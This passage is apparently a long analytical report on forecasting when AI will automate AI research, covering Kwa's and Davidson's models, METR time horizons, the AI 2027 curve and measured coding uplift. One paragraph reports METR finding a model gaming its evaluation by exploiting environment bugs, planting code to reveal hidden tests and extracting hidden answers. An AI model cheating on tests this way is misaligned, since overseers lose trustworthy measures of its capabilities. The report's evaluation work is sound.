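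Measurements of partial automation are more informative, because they show how fast the automated share is rising. In Kwa's model, the odds f/(1−f), where f is the automated share, multiply by a constant factor each year as long as effective compute grows at a constant rate. Suppose the share rises from 25% to 40% in a year. The odds have doubled, from 1/3 to 2/3, and at that rate the share reaches 99% after another 7.2 years. If the true share at the second measurement was 50%, the odds have tripled and the share reaches 99% after only 4.2 years (own arithmetic). In this example, an error of ten percentage points in one measurement moves the forecast by three years. The extrapolation also assumes an S-shaped curve, and the last tasks could be much harder to automate than that curve implies. Davidson's model has the same weakness, since he interpolates between 20% and 100%.

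This calculation needs no figure for compute as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate. That helps because developers of the leading closed models rarely publish how much compute they used for training, and outsiders have few good estimates for recent models. If the growth rate changes, forecasters can correct the date only if they know how fast effective compute grew while the share was rising. For example, if growth slowed from 13x to 5x a year after the second measurement, a forecast of 7.2 years would become 11.5 (own arithmetic).

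### Why training compute separates runs poorly

Training compute can't separate runs of Kwa's model that differ only in the compute needed to automate AI research, even though companies' spending on chips is easier to see than AI's share of their research. Compute is an input to the model, so both runs use the same compute series.

Compute can distinguish between runs in models where investment responds to automation. In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of the economy's tasks. The fraction of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a cap. Runs that reach 6% at different dates will therefore differ in training compute soon afterwards. *GATE* has an optional extension in which investors are unsure how much automation a given amount of compute will produce, and revise their beliefs as they see results.

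A surge in spending shows what investors believe about how much compute is needed to automate AI research, but they may be wrong, and companies also buy chips to serve customers. The surge also increases the available compute, so whatever the requirement is, a forecaster should expect automation sooner without concluding that it takes less compute than previously thought.

### What companies report about the automated share

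The fast and slow automation runs from the last section both start with AI able to do 40% of research tasks. After six months the share is 61% in the fast run and 48% in the slow one, and after a year it is 79% and 55%. A direct measurement of this share with an error of 10 percentage points would separate the runs after about four months, and one with an error of 20 points would separate them after about nine. The gap never exceeds about 27 points, because the fast run approaches its ceiling while the slow one catches up (own arithmetic).

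Anthropic has published two figures for the share of its work done by its model Claude, and they are much further apart than that. In June 2026, it reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work.

If automating 80% of code meant automating 80% of research tasks, the formula 1/(1−f), where f is the share of tasks automated, would imply a 5x speedup of research labour. Davidson treats that formula as a minimum, because AI can also do far more of each automated task than people did. His best guess for the upper limit is the cube of the minimum, or 125x here.

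The premise is wrong, however, because the formula weights tasks by the human time they take, whereas a share of merged code measures volume. AI can raise its share by writing code that nobody would otherwise have written. Anthropic's contributors now each merge eight times as much code per day as before, so the 20% that AI didn't write is up to 1.6 times what each contributor used to merge, if both figures count code in the same way (own arithmetic). AI's share could therefore have reached 80% without people writing any less code.

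Coding is also only part of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, with coding mostly in the design stage. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and AI saves 80% of that half. The automated share is then 40% and the speedup is 1.67x. If researchers spend half of the saved time instructing the AI and checking its code, the speedup falls to 1.25x (own arithmetic).

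Anthropic's 26%, from its R&D Automation Index, is closer to the input the models use, because it covers research work as a whole. Using it as f gives a speedup of 1.35x. The index's growth is harder to interpret. It was below 1% in February 2026, so the odds, f/(1 − f), rose at least 35-fold in six months, compared with 2.4-fold at the fastest automation velocity Kwa considers. If the odds kept rising at that pace, Claude would lead over 90% of the work by February 2027 (own arithmetic).

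More probably, the index measures something narrower than Kwa's f. Work counts only once Claude leads it under human supervision, so many projects in which Claude's role has grown gradually could start to count within a few months. The index also records what Claude does at Anthropic, whereas f is what AI could do, and a company can change its working practices faster than its models improve. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which adds another source of error. If growth over the next few readings slows sharply well below 90%, that would suggest a threshold effect, although slow adoption could cause the same slowdown.

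OpenAI usefully sorts its data on agent tasks by length. Help Net Security reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that over half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. That figure leaves out failed attempts. If 70% of attempts succeeded, for example, fewer than 35% of all attempts would have succeeded without help (own arithmetic). To estimate the automated share of research from such figures, forecasters would also need to know how much research time goes into tasks of each length and how long a typical intervention takes.

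*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has proposed a threshold at which its measures would trigger limits on automation. Forecasters would need to set their own thresholds before the results come in to tell which run a result counts against.

### Better measures of the share

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies and outside researchers to track, and recommend combining them because each has serious flaws. Benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and rising scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. Surveys are cheap, but staff may overrate a new tool or stop noticing the help they get from an old one. Staff may also leave out tasks that AI has completely taken over, because they no longer consider those tasks part of the job.

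Companies already know how many researchers they employ and how much of their research budget goes to compute, but these metrics would do little to separate matched runs, which share the same labour and compute inputs to Kwa's model. Real companies may respond to automation by hiring fewer people, though Chan and colleagues point out that headcount could stay high or even rise while people still do work that slows the rest. How companies divide their compute is a more promising metric, since automation should shift compute towards running AI systems internally. In Davidson's model, the fraction of compute that runs AI for software research rises quickly after investors wake up to AI's potential, to a cap of about 20%.

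The metric closest to f is how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify what researchers do on screen, separating their own coding, experiments and analysis from instructing AI and checking its output. Unlike the share of merged code, this would count the hours spent supervising AI. It would miss thinking done away from the computer, and a change in company priorities could shift the results without any change in automation. Some staff would also object to the monitoring.

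Time records show which tasks people still work on, but not whether AI could do those tasks without them. To test this, Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to AI alone, to people alone, and to people working with AI. If adding a person no longer improves on the AI's result, AI can do the task. Such a trial would estimate f directly if it used a representative sample of a company's real work and weighted each task by the time it takes people. Most existing tasks of this kind are tidier than real research. Human participants also vary in skill, which makes results from different years hard to compare. Giving the same tasks to older models too would avoid part of this problem, because every model could be compared with the same human results.

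## Task time horizons and the shape of their growth

METR gives the same tasks to people and to successive AI models. It reports the results as time horizons and does not estimate how much of a company's research AI could take over. The series goes back to 2019, and its trend has been steady enough for forecasters to extend it years ahead. They disagree about whether the trend will stay steady or accelerate.

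### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a computer can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For the rest it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

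P(success) = σ(a − b × log₂ d)

Here d is the time a human takes to do the task, σ is the same logistic function as in Kwa's model, and a and b are constants fitted to each agent. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, which is 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve gives an 80% chance.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so the odds on any one task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

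The human completion times come from people who are new to the task. METR likens them to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone familiar with the project. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier work. Forecasters predicting when AI could replace a company's engineers have to allow for both effects.

### From a horizon to a date

Forecasters have to guess both the time horizon at which an AI would count as an Automated Coder and how horizons will grow until then. In the timeline model published with *AI 2027*, Nikola Jurkovic set the threshold at an 80% horizon of 1.5 months, while Eli Lifland set it at 10 years to allow for METR's tasks being tidier than real work. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's.

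How much that matters depends on the shape of the growth curve. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 4 hours. The table shows how many months after that model the horizon would reach each threshold if the next doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more (own arithmetic). The last row uses the 125-year horizon from the earlier comparison of four growth curves.

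| Threshold (80% horizon) | 10% less | Same | 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 19 | 24 | 31 |
| 10 years | 29 | 49 | 89 |
| 125 years | 33 | 64 | 143 |

Disagreement about the threshold hardly matters if doublings speed up, because the curve then passes through the long horizons in a few months, but it shifts forecasts by many years if doublings slow down.

The AI Futures Model works in effective compute instead of calendar time. Its disputed parameter is the doubling difficulty growth factor. Each doubling of the horizon takes that factor times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. With a factor of 1, every doubling requires multiplying effective compute by the same amount. If a doubling takes four months while effective compute grows 13x a year, that amount is 2.35. Going from a 4-hour horizon to a 10-year one then takes about 37,000 times more effective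 compute. With a factor of 0.9 it takes about 500 times more, and with 1.1 about 180 million times more (own arithmetic).

This is how the parameter can produce the range from 2028 to 2049 in Kwa's METR note. Requirements in the hundreds or thousands are met while compute is still growing fast. Much larger ones are still unmet in the 2030s, when compute grows more slowly in the AI Futures Model and each further tenfold increase takes longer. A user of the model's website who set the factor to 1 got an Automated Coder in 2042. Kwa left the time horizon out of his own model for this reason.

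### The curve in AI 2027

The most thorough criticism of faster-than-exponential curves came in 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal and who worked through the text and code of the *AI 2027* timeline model. That model dated the "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve and about 40% to a faster one. On the faster curve, the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes in 2025, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time. As an equation:

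h(t) = h₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1−α))

Here h₀ is the starting horizon, T the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. When t reaches T/α, the bracketed term falls to zero and the horizon becomes infinite. With the model's central values, that happens after 45 months.

T/α does not depend on the starting horizon or the threshold. As titotal pointed out, the model could start from a nanosecond and require a horizon of a trillion years, and the curve would still reach superhuman coders before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran a similar test, starting the full simulation at 15 nanoseconds. The median moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

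Another objection was that the forecasters put no uncertainty on the starting horizon or on α, which was among the most influential numbers in the model. They also added a speedup from AI-assisted research to both curves, so even their "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran that speedup backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3–30%. Two curves with three fitted parameters each could also follow METR's points closely, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

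Lifland read the critique before publication. He disagreed with titotal about method and philosophy but accepted several points. He agreed to withdraw one argument for faster growth, which was based on the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. Titotal had shown that this argument was either invalid or evidence against faster growth. Lifland's revised model used a range of values for α and handled the research speedup differently. The infinite horizon is less of a problem if the curve only has to hold up to the threshold, where the model switched to another method. But the forecast still depends on α, and none of the original arguments showed that α should be 10%.

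The fast curve now looks more accurate than it did in August 2025, when *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another forum user called this strong evidence against the *AI 2027* chart, whose faster-than-exponential line predicted 4 hours by the end of that year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours a few months later than the line predicted. This one result is a poor test of the curve, however, because a constant doubling time slightly shorter than METR's would have led to the same point.

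### Whether longer tasks get easier

Two mechanisms could make time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and only one of them concerns the disputed parameter. AI could speed up research, which would make effective compute grow faster. Horizons would then double sooner, even if each doubling took as much effective compute as before. Alternatively, each doubling could take less effective compute than the one before. A plot of horizons against release dates cannot distinguish between these mechanisms.

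Some evidence now suggests that progress has sped up. METR found that Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam notes that in METR's sample, each five-point rise on the similar Epoch index has accompanied one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, and a 1.9-fold acceleration would shorten that to about two months (own arithmetic).

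The finding has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change in the growth rate. Only the results from unreleased models rule that out. Even if the acceleration is real, the doubling difficulty growth factor would still be unknown.

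The argument for a factor below 1 is that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-day to two-day tasks may require new abilities, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, while someone who can manage a one-month project may need little more to manage a two-month one. *AI 2027* guesses that the step from a week to a year might be half as hard as the step from an hour to a week. Titotal doubted this even for people, since an amateur with tutorials can get through a week's job but a year's job requires experience. It seems even more doubtful for AI systems, which learn from examples, because the internet has many worked examples of short tasks and few of long ones.

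The forecasters also did not fully accept the argument that an AI better than any human should have an infinite horizon. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, rather than how it compares with humans, and humans also fail more often at longer tasks. As long as an AI's success rate keeps falling with task length, its horizon stays finite.

The speedup since 2024 could come from a temporary surge in reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about 10x a year, up from 3x before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute. Until then, companies can scale up reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute. METR's original 2025 paper also warned that training models to act as agents might give a one-time boost.

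Part of the trend's shape may also come from using human completion time to measure task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

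Horizons grew faster after passing 30 minutes, although steady growth in underlying ability should have made them grow more slowly. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to an hour, doubling every 5.6 months. From there to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, it rose to about 12 hours, doubling every 3.3 months (own arithmetic). So Fithian's result strengthens the case that progress sped up after early 2025, provided METR's human times for long tasks are sound, but it is weak evidence on whether the speedup will continue.

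### When the curves separate

Take two runs that agree today on the horizon and on the next doubling, which takes four months. In one, every doubling takes four months. In the other, each takes 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite at 4/0.1 = 40 months. The growth since the start is (own arithmetic):

| Months | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
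| 6 | 2.8x | 2.9x | 1.03x |
| 12 | 8x | 10x | 1.3x |
| 18 | 23x | 51x | 2.3x |
| 24 | 64x | 415x | 6.5x |
| 30 | 181x | 9,100x | 50x |

METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is also a factor of 6.5. With an interval that wide, both runs' predictions could fit inside it until the two years are up. If the estimate exactly matched one run's prediction, a gap of about 2.5x would exclude the other, and the runs take 19 months to diverge that far (own arithmetic).

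Even this is optimistic, because a defender of constant doubling can change the doubling time. A horizon that doubles every 84 days also grows 415-fold in two years and stays within a factor of two of the accelerating run throughout (own arithmetic). This adjustment is hard to rule out because METR (2026), in its post on the Time Horizon 1.1 task suite, put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since 2019. Over two years, those rates give growth of about 290x, 48x and 13x (own arithmetic), so the choice of starting year changes the forecast more than the curvature does.

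More frequent measurements would show whether doubling times are getting shorter within a single series, but only if measurement errors stay the same from one model to the next.

### What else moves the measurement

Some errors stay roughly constant, so they change the measured horizons but have little effect on the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A bias that grows with task length might affect the trend more. For example, the trend could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler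 has asked for the data to check this.

When METR changed its tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, though the model hadn't changed. In March 2026 METR then corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. According to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. An error that inflates recent models' horizons most can look like acceleration. At 20%, this error was almost as large as the gap between the two runs after a year.

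Cheating distorts horizon estimates more, because some models cheat more than others. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and used methods that the tasks forbade. On one task it planted code in an early submission to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could count such runs as failures, count them as successes, or exclude them, and the estimated horizon depends heavily on that choice. It did not consider the resulting figures robust. If newer models cheat more, the scoring rule affects the slope of the trend as well as its level.

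### A ceiling below the point of separation

The suite also has too few hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people 8 hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, a few long tasks determine where its success curve crosses 50%. METR now warns on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

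If the two runs above start at Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours in METR's January table, the accelerating run reaches the 16-hour ceiling after 6.2 months and the constant run after 6.3. At that point their horizons differ by about 3%. To measure the 6.5-fold gap at two years, METR would need tasks that take people 340 to 2,200 hours, or two months to more than a year of full-time work (own arithmetic). Paying several people to attempt enough tasks of that length would be slow and expensive, and a model could become obsolete before they finished.

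Real models outgrew the suite just as quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports a January 2026 forecast that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in the spring Mythos Preview exceeded the longest horizon the suite could measure. The forecast soon looked too low, but the suite could not be used to measure by how much.

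### The results since

METR has since moved towards longer, messier tasks. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual argument. In November it updated the time-horizon plot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

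The new suite includes tasks far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Continued exponential growth counts against an early slowdown, but it is weak evidence against acceleration because the two runs in the example differ by only 5% after seven months (own arithmetic).

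Companies' internal records avoid the ceiling because researchers keep giving AI harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve through the middle of those two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes (own arithmetic). The latter is far outside the measured bands, but Naam, who adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, also gets about 16 minutes. His case against the benchmark rests partly on the slow growth at 80%.

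At a 50% success rate, the same records show a trend similar to METR's. The 50% and 80% trends differ because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length and moves its 50% and 80% points by different amounts. Researchers may also have given the October models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. A forecaster would therefore see slow growth in these records with the Automated Coder's threshold set at 80%, but a doubling time close to METR's with it set at 50%. The AI Futures Project's newer anchor, coding uplift, does not require choosing a success rate.

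## Measured speedup of AI engineers

At a coding uplift of 2x, a company's software engineers do as much work in one month as they would in two without AI. The AI Futures Project now gives uplift more weight than the time horizon when it forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, because forecasters have a clearer idea of how much uplift to expect at that milestone. It concedes that time horizons are easier to measure. Estimates of uplift published in 2026 range from 1.04x to 4x, partly because the people making them measured different things.

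### Speed, value and output

AI can make technical workers much faster while only slightly increasing the value of their work, meaning how much useful work gets done. METR (2026) gives an example similar to the following in a survey of technical workers. A researcher spends four hours of a forty-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI made no difference to the other 36 hours, repeating the week's work without it would take 3.9 weeks. But without AI, the researcher would probably never have built the site. The gain in value is therefore closer to the input required for takeoff and timeline models than the time saved on whatever tasks people now choose.

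Some of the work AI does at AI companies is like this. Anthropic found that 8.6% of the tasks its staff gave to Claude Code, its coding agent, fixed minor problems that people would typically have put off.

The amount of code is an even worse guide, because AI can write longer code that does the same job. The eightfold rise in code per contributor at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence about coding uplift. Counting finished products would avoid that problem but could miss gains, since a team may use its extra time to improve a product already released.

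Even a figure for useful work can refer to either a serial or a parallel speedup. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defines both by what a company would accept in exchange for giving up AI. The serial speedup is the X at which the company would be indifferent between keeping AI and having all its employees work X times as fast. The parallel speedup is the X at which it would be indifferent between keeping AI and having X times as many employees with similar skills. Ten times the staff is worth much less than the same staff at ten times the speed, so the same amount of AI help produces a larger parallel speedup.

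Research speeds up by less than its engineers do, because experiments also need compute. Greenblatt roughly models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour means serial speed. He also assumes that software accounts for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. A 4x serial speedup then makes software progress about 2.15x faster and AI progress about 1.75x faster. He considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make AI progress between 1.3x and 2.1x faster (own arithmetic).

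Anthropic expects a much smaller effect. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, it estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times the 4x uplift that its staff reported, or about 40x. Greenblatt's formula requires about 5x, and he understands the AI Futures Model to require about 8x. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, Anthropic's figure corresponds to a labour exponent of about 0.25 (own arithmetic). That is far below Greenblatt's 0.55 but within Kwa's range for the returns to parallel labour. The estimates may therefore conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's staff may have been thinking of something closer to having extra colleagues than to working faster.

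### The three-parameter model

The AI Futures Project's simplest forecast assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. Subtracting 1 matters because an uplift of 1x means no help at all. A rise from 1.1x to 1.2x doubles the gain, and so does a rise from 2x to 3x. If u₀ is the uplift today, D the doubling time and U the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, the wait is

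t = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were 2x for today's uplift, five months for the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus one) and 20x for the Automated Coder threshold. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. The table shows how this date changes when one of his estimates changes (own arithmetic).

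| | Uplift today | Doubling time | Threshold | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months |
| Slower growth | 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months |
| Higher threshold | 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months |
| Lower uplift today | 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months |
| Higher uplift today | 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time but depends only on the logarithm of the other two numbers. If today's gain were half as large, the wait would be one doubling time longer, which is five months on Kokotajlo's estimates. An error in the doubling time changes the length of every doubling until the milestone.

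The threshold is the least well-founded of the three numbers, though it matters least. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x in the median case. The forecasters lower this to 20x because the model doesn't account for coding tasks that AI can do, but less efficiently than people. A commenter on their post questioned whether any speedup of human coders could show that a company would give them up. In Kwa's model, where the speedup is 1/(1−f) and f is the share of tasks AI can do, people still do 5% of the tasks at an uplift of 20x. If AI cannot do that 5% at all, a company without engineers would produce nothing. The threshold makes sense only if AI could do the remaining tasks badly or expensively. Direct tests of AI working alone would be better evidence of this than any measurement of uplift.

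The assumption of steady doubling also fails near the end of the full model. In that model, the automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, so it reaches 100% at a finite level of capability. The extra 5% reflects the assumption that AI will eventually do every coding task at least as well as people. Adding the 105% ceiling to Kwa's formula shortens Kokotajlo's 21 months to about 18 (own arithmetic). The ceiling has little effect on uplift today, so it would be hard to detect in current measurements.

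### What the doubling time reveals

The doubling time is also worth measuring because it determines automation velocity, v, one of the two parameters that move Kwa's forecast most. Subtracting 1 from his formula for uplift gives

u − 1 = f / (1−f)

The right-hand side is the odds of the automated share, which in his model are a simple power of effective compute:

u − 1 = (C × S / E)^v

E is again the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the gain grows g^v-fold, and its doubling time in months is

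D = 12 × ln 2 / (v × ln g)

The compute requirement, E, has dropped out, so it affects how large uplift is today but not how quickly the gain doubles. At 13x growth a year, the doubling time is about 3.2 months multiplied by 1/v. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, which gives a doubling time of about 5 to 14 months (own arithmetic).

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is therefore at the fast edge of Kwa's range. According to the METR note, Kwa's colleague David Rein thinks 1/v is between 2.1 and 4.2, which implies a doubling time of 7 to 14 months. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates, Rein's range would put the Automated Coder 29 to 58 months away instead of 21 (own arithmetic).

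Converting a measured doubling time into v requires an estimate of how fast effective compute is growing. If it grows 20x a year rather than 13x, a five-month doubling time corresponds to a 1/v of 1.8 instead of 1.5 (own arithmetic). The date of the Automated Coder doesn't need this conversion unless growth in effective compute changes. A fast doubling in coding uplift could also overstate the velocity for AI research as a whole, which Kwa's f covers, because coding is the part of research where AI has made the most progress.

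### Trials with working developers

Randomised trials measure uplift without relying on developers' own estimates. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on mature projects where they had worked for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Their uplift was about 0.84x, while they thought it was 1.25x (own arithmetic).

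Those tools are long out of date, so the 0.84x figure is now of historical interest. The gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the speedup measured is still informative, because METR knows of no other study that collected both from the same developers on the same measure.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It cut the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. The central estimates correspond to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x (own arithmetic). METR considers them a poor guide to the true effect, which it thinks was probably larger.

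The speedup was hard to measure because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and METR had made refusal easier by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers also worked on other things while waiting for agents, which made it hard to record the time they spent on each task.

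A trial can miss most of the speedup from AI if developers withhold even a small share of their work. Suppose AI makes four fifths of a developer's work 1.04 times as fast and the remaining fifth ten times as fast. Her overall speedup is 1.27x, but the trial measures 1.04x if she submits only tasks from the first group (own arithmetic). The tasks that were actually withheld probably had smaller speedups than tenfold on average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 6% speedup across the whole sample, and between 5% and 25% depending on the tasks and developers. The estimate reached only about 20% even when the author chose values that favoured high speedups, to see how much selection might matter.

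Kokotajlo treats a 1.04x speedup as roughly a lower bound for 2026. That seems reasonable, because models have improved a lot since the trial and the trial's main bias lowers its estimate. The developers in the trial worked on their own open-source projects, so engineers at an AI company may gain more or less from the same tools.

### What staff report

AI companies have far better access to the people whose uplift matters, but so far they have mostly relied on those people's own estimates. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes seven staff members who each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. Six gave a figure, ranging from a 15% gain to about 100%. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people, deliberately including some who were not heavy users, and their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. For Mythos Preview, it reported only a geometric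 mean, on the order of 4x, from a survey that METR describes as a 130-person Slack poll.

| Model | Date | People surveyed | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 7 | median 1.25x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 130 | geometric mean about 4x |

Greenblatt doubts the 4x figure. He estimated the serial speedup at about 1.55x in the spring of 2026, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. If he became convinced that the speedup was really 4x, he would shorten his median forecast for the Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years. He also complained that Anthropic had not published the survey question or how long people spent answering it. He acknowledges that his own numbers are low-confidence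 guesses, but they refer to a defined quantity.

Anthropic's own checks support some scepticism. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5, the model's successor, that AI's help was well short of a sustained doubling of the pace of progress and was concentrated in engineering execution. The company did not publish most of the measurements behind that judgement.

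METR's later estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup in Anthropic's progress makes the 4x figure seem less implausible. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7-fold speedup in progress requires a serial speedup of about 3.7x, or between 2.8x and 11x across the exponents he finds plausible (own arithmetic). However, the estimate came months after the staff survey, when Anthropic had newer models.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It used three questions to estimate how much AI changed the value of their work. One asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and another asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire. The median estimates for value were between 1.4x and 2x, and the median estimate for speed was 3x.

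METR lists several reasons for caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may think about AI more than most. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could see had overstated their gains. The median respondent would give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is broadly consistent with a substantial gain, but it is weak evidence because the employer receives most of the value of an employee's extra output.

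### When a biased survey still shows the trend

Two surveys can disagree about the level of uplift and agree about its doubling time. Suppose staff report k times their true gain, so that

reported uplift − 1 = k × (true uplift − 1)

The doubling time depends on the ratio between two readings, so k cancels if it is the same both times. If a company's staff always report three times the true gain, the measured level will be three times too high, but the doubling time will still be correct. If k changes between readings, that change becomes part of the measured trend.

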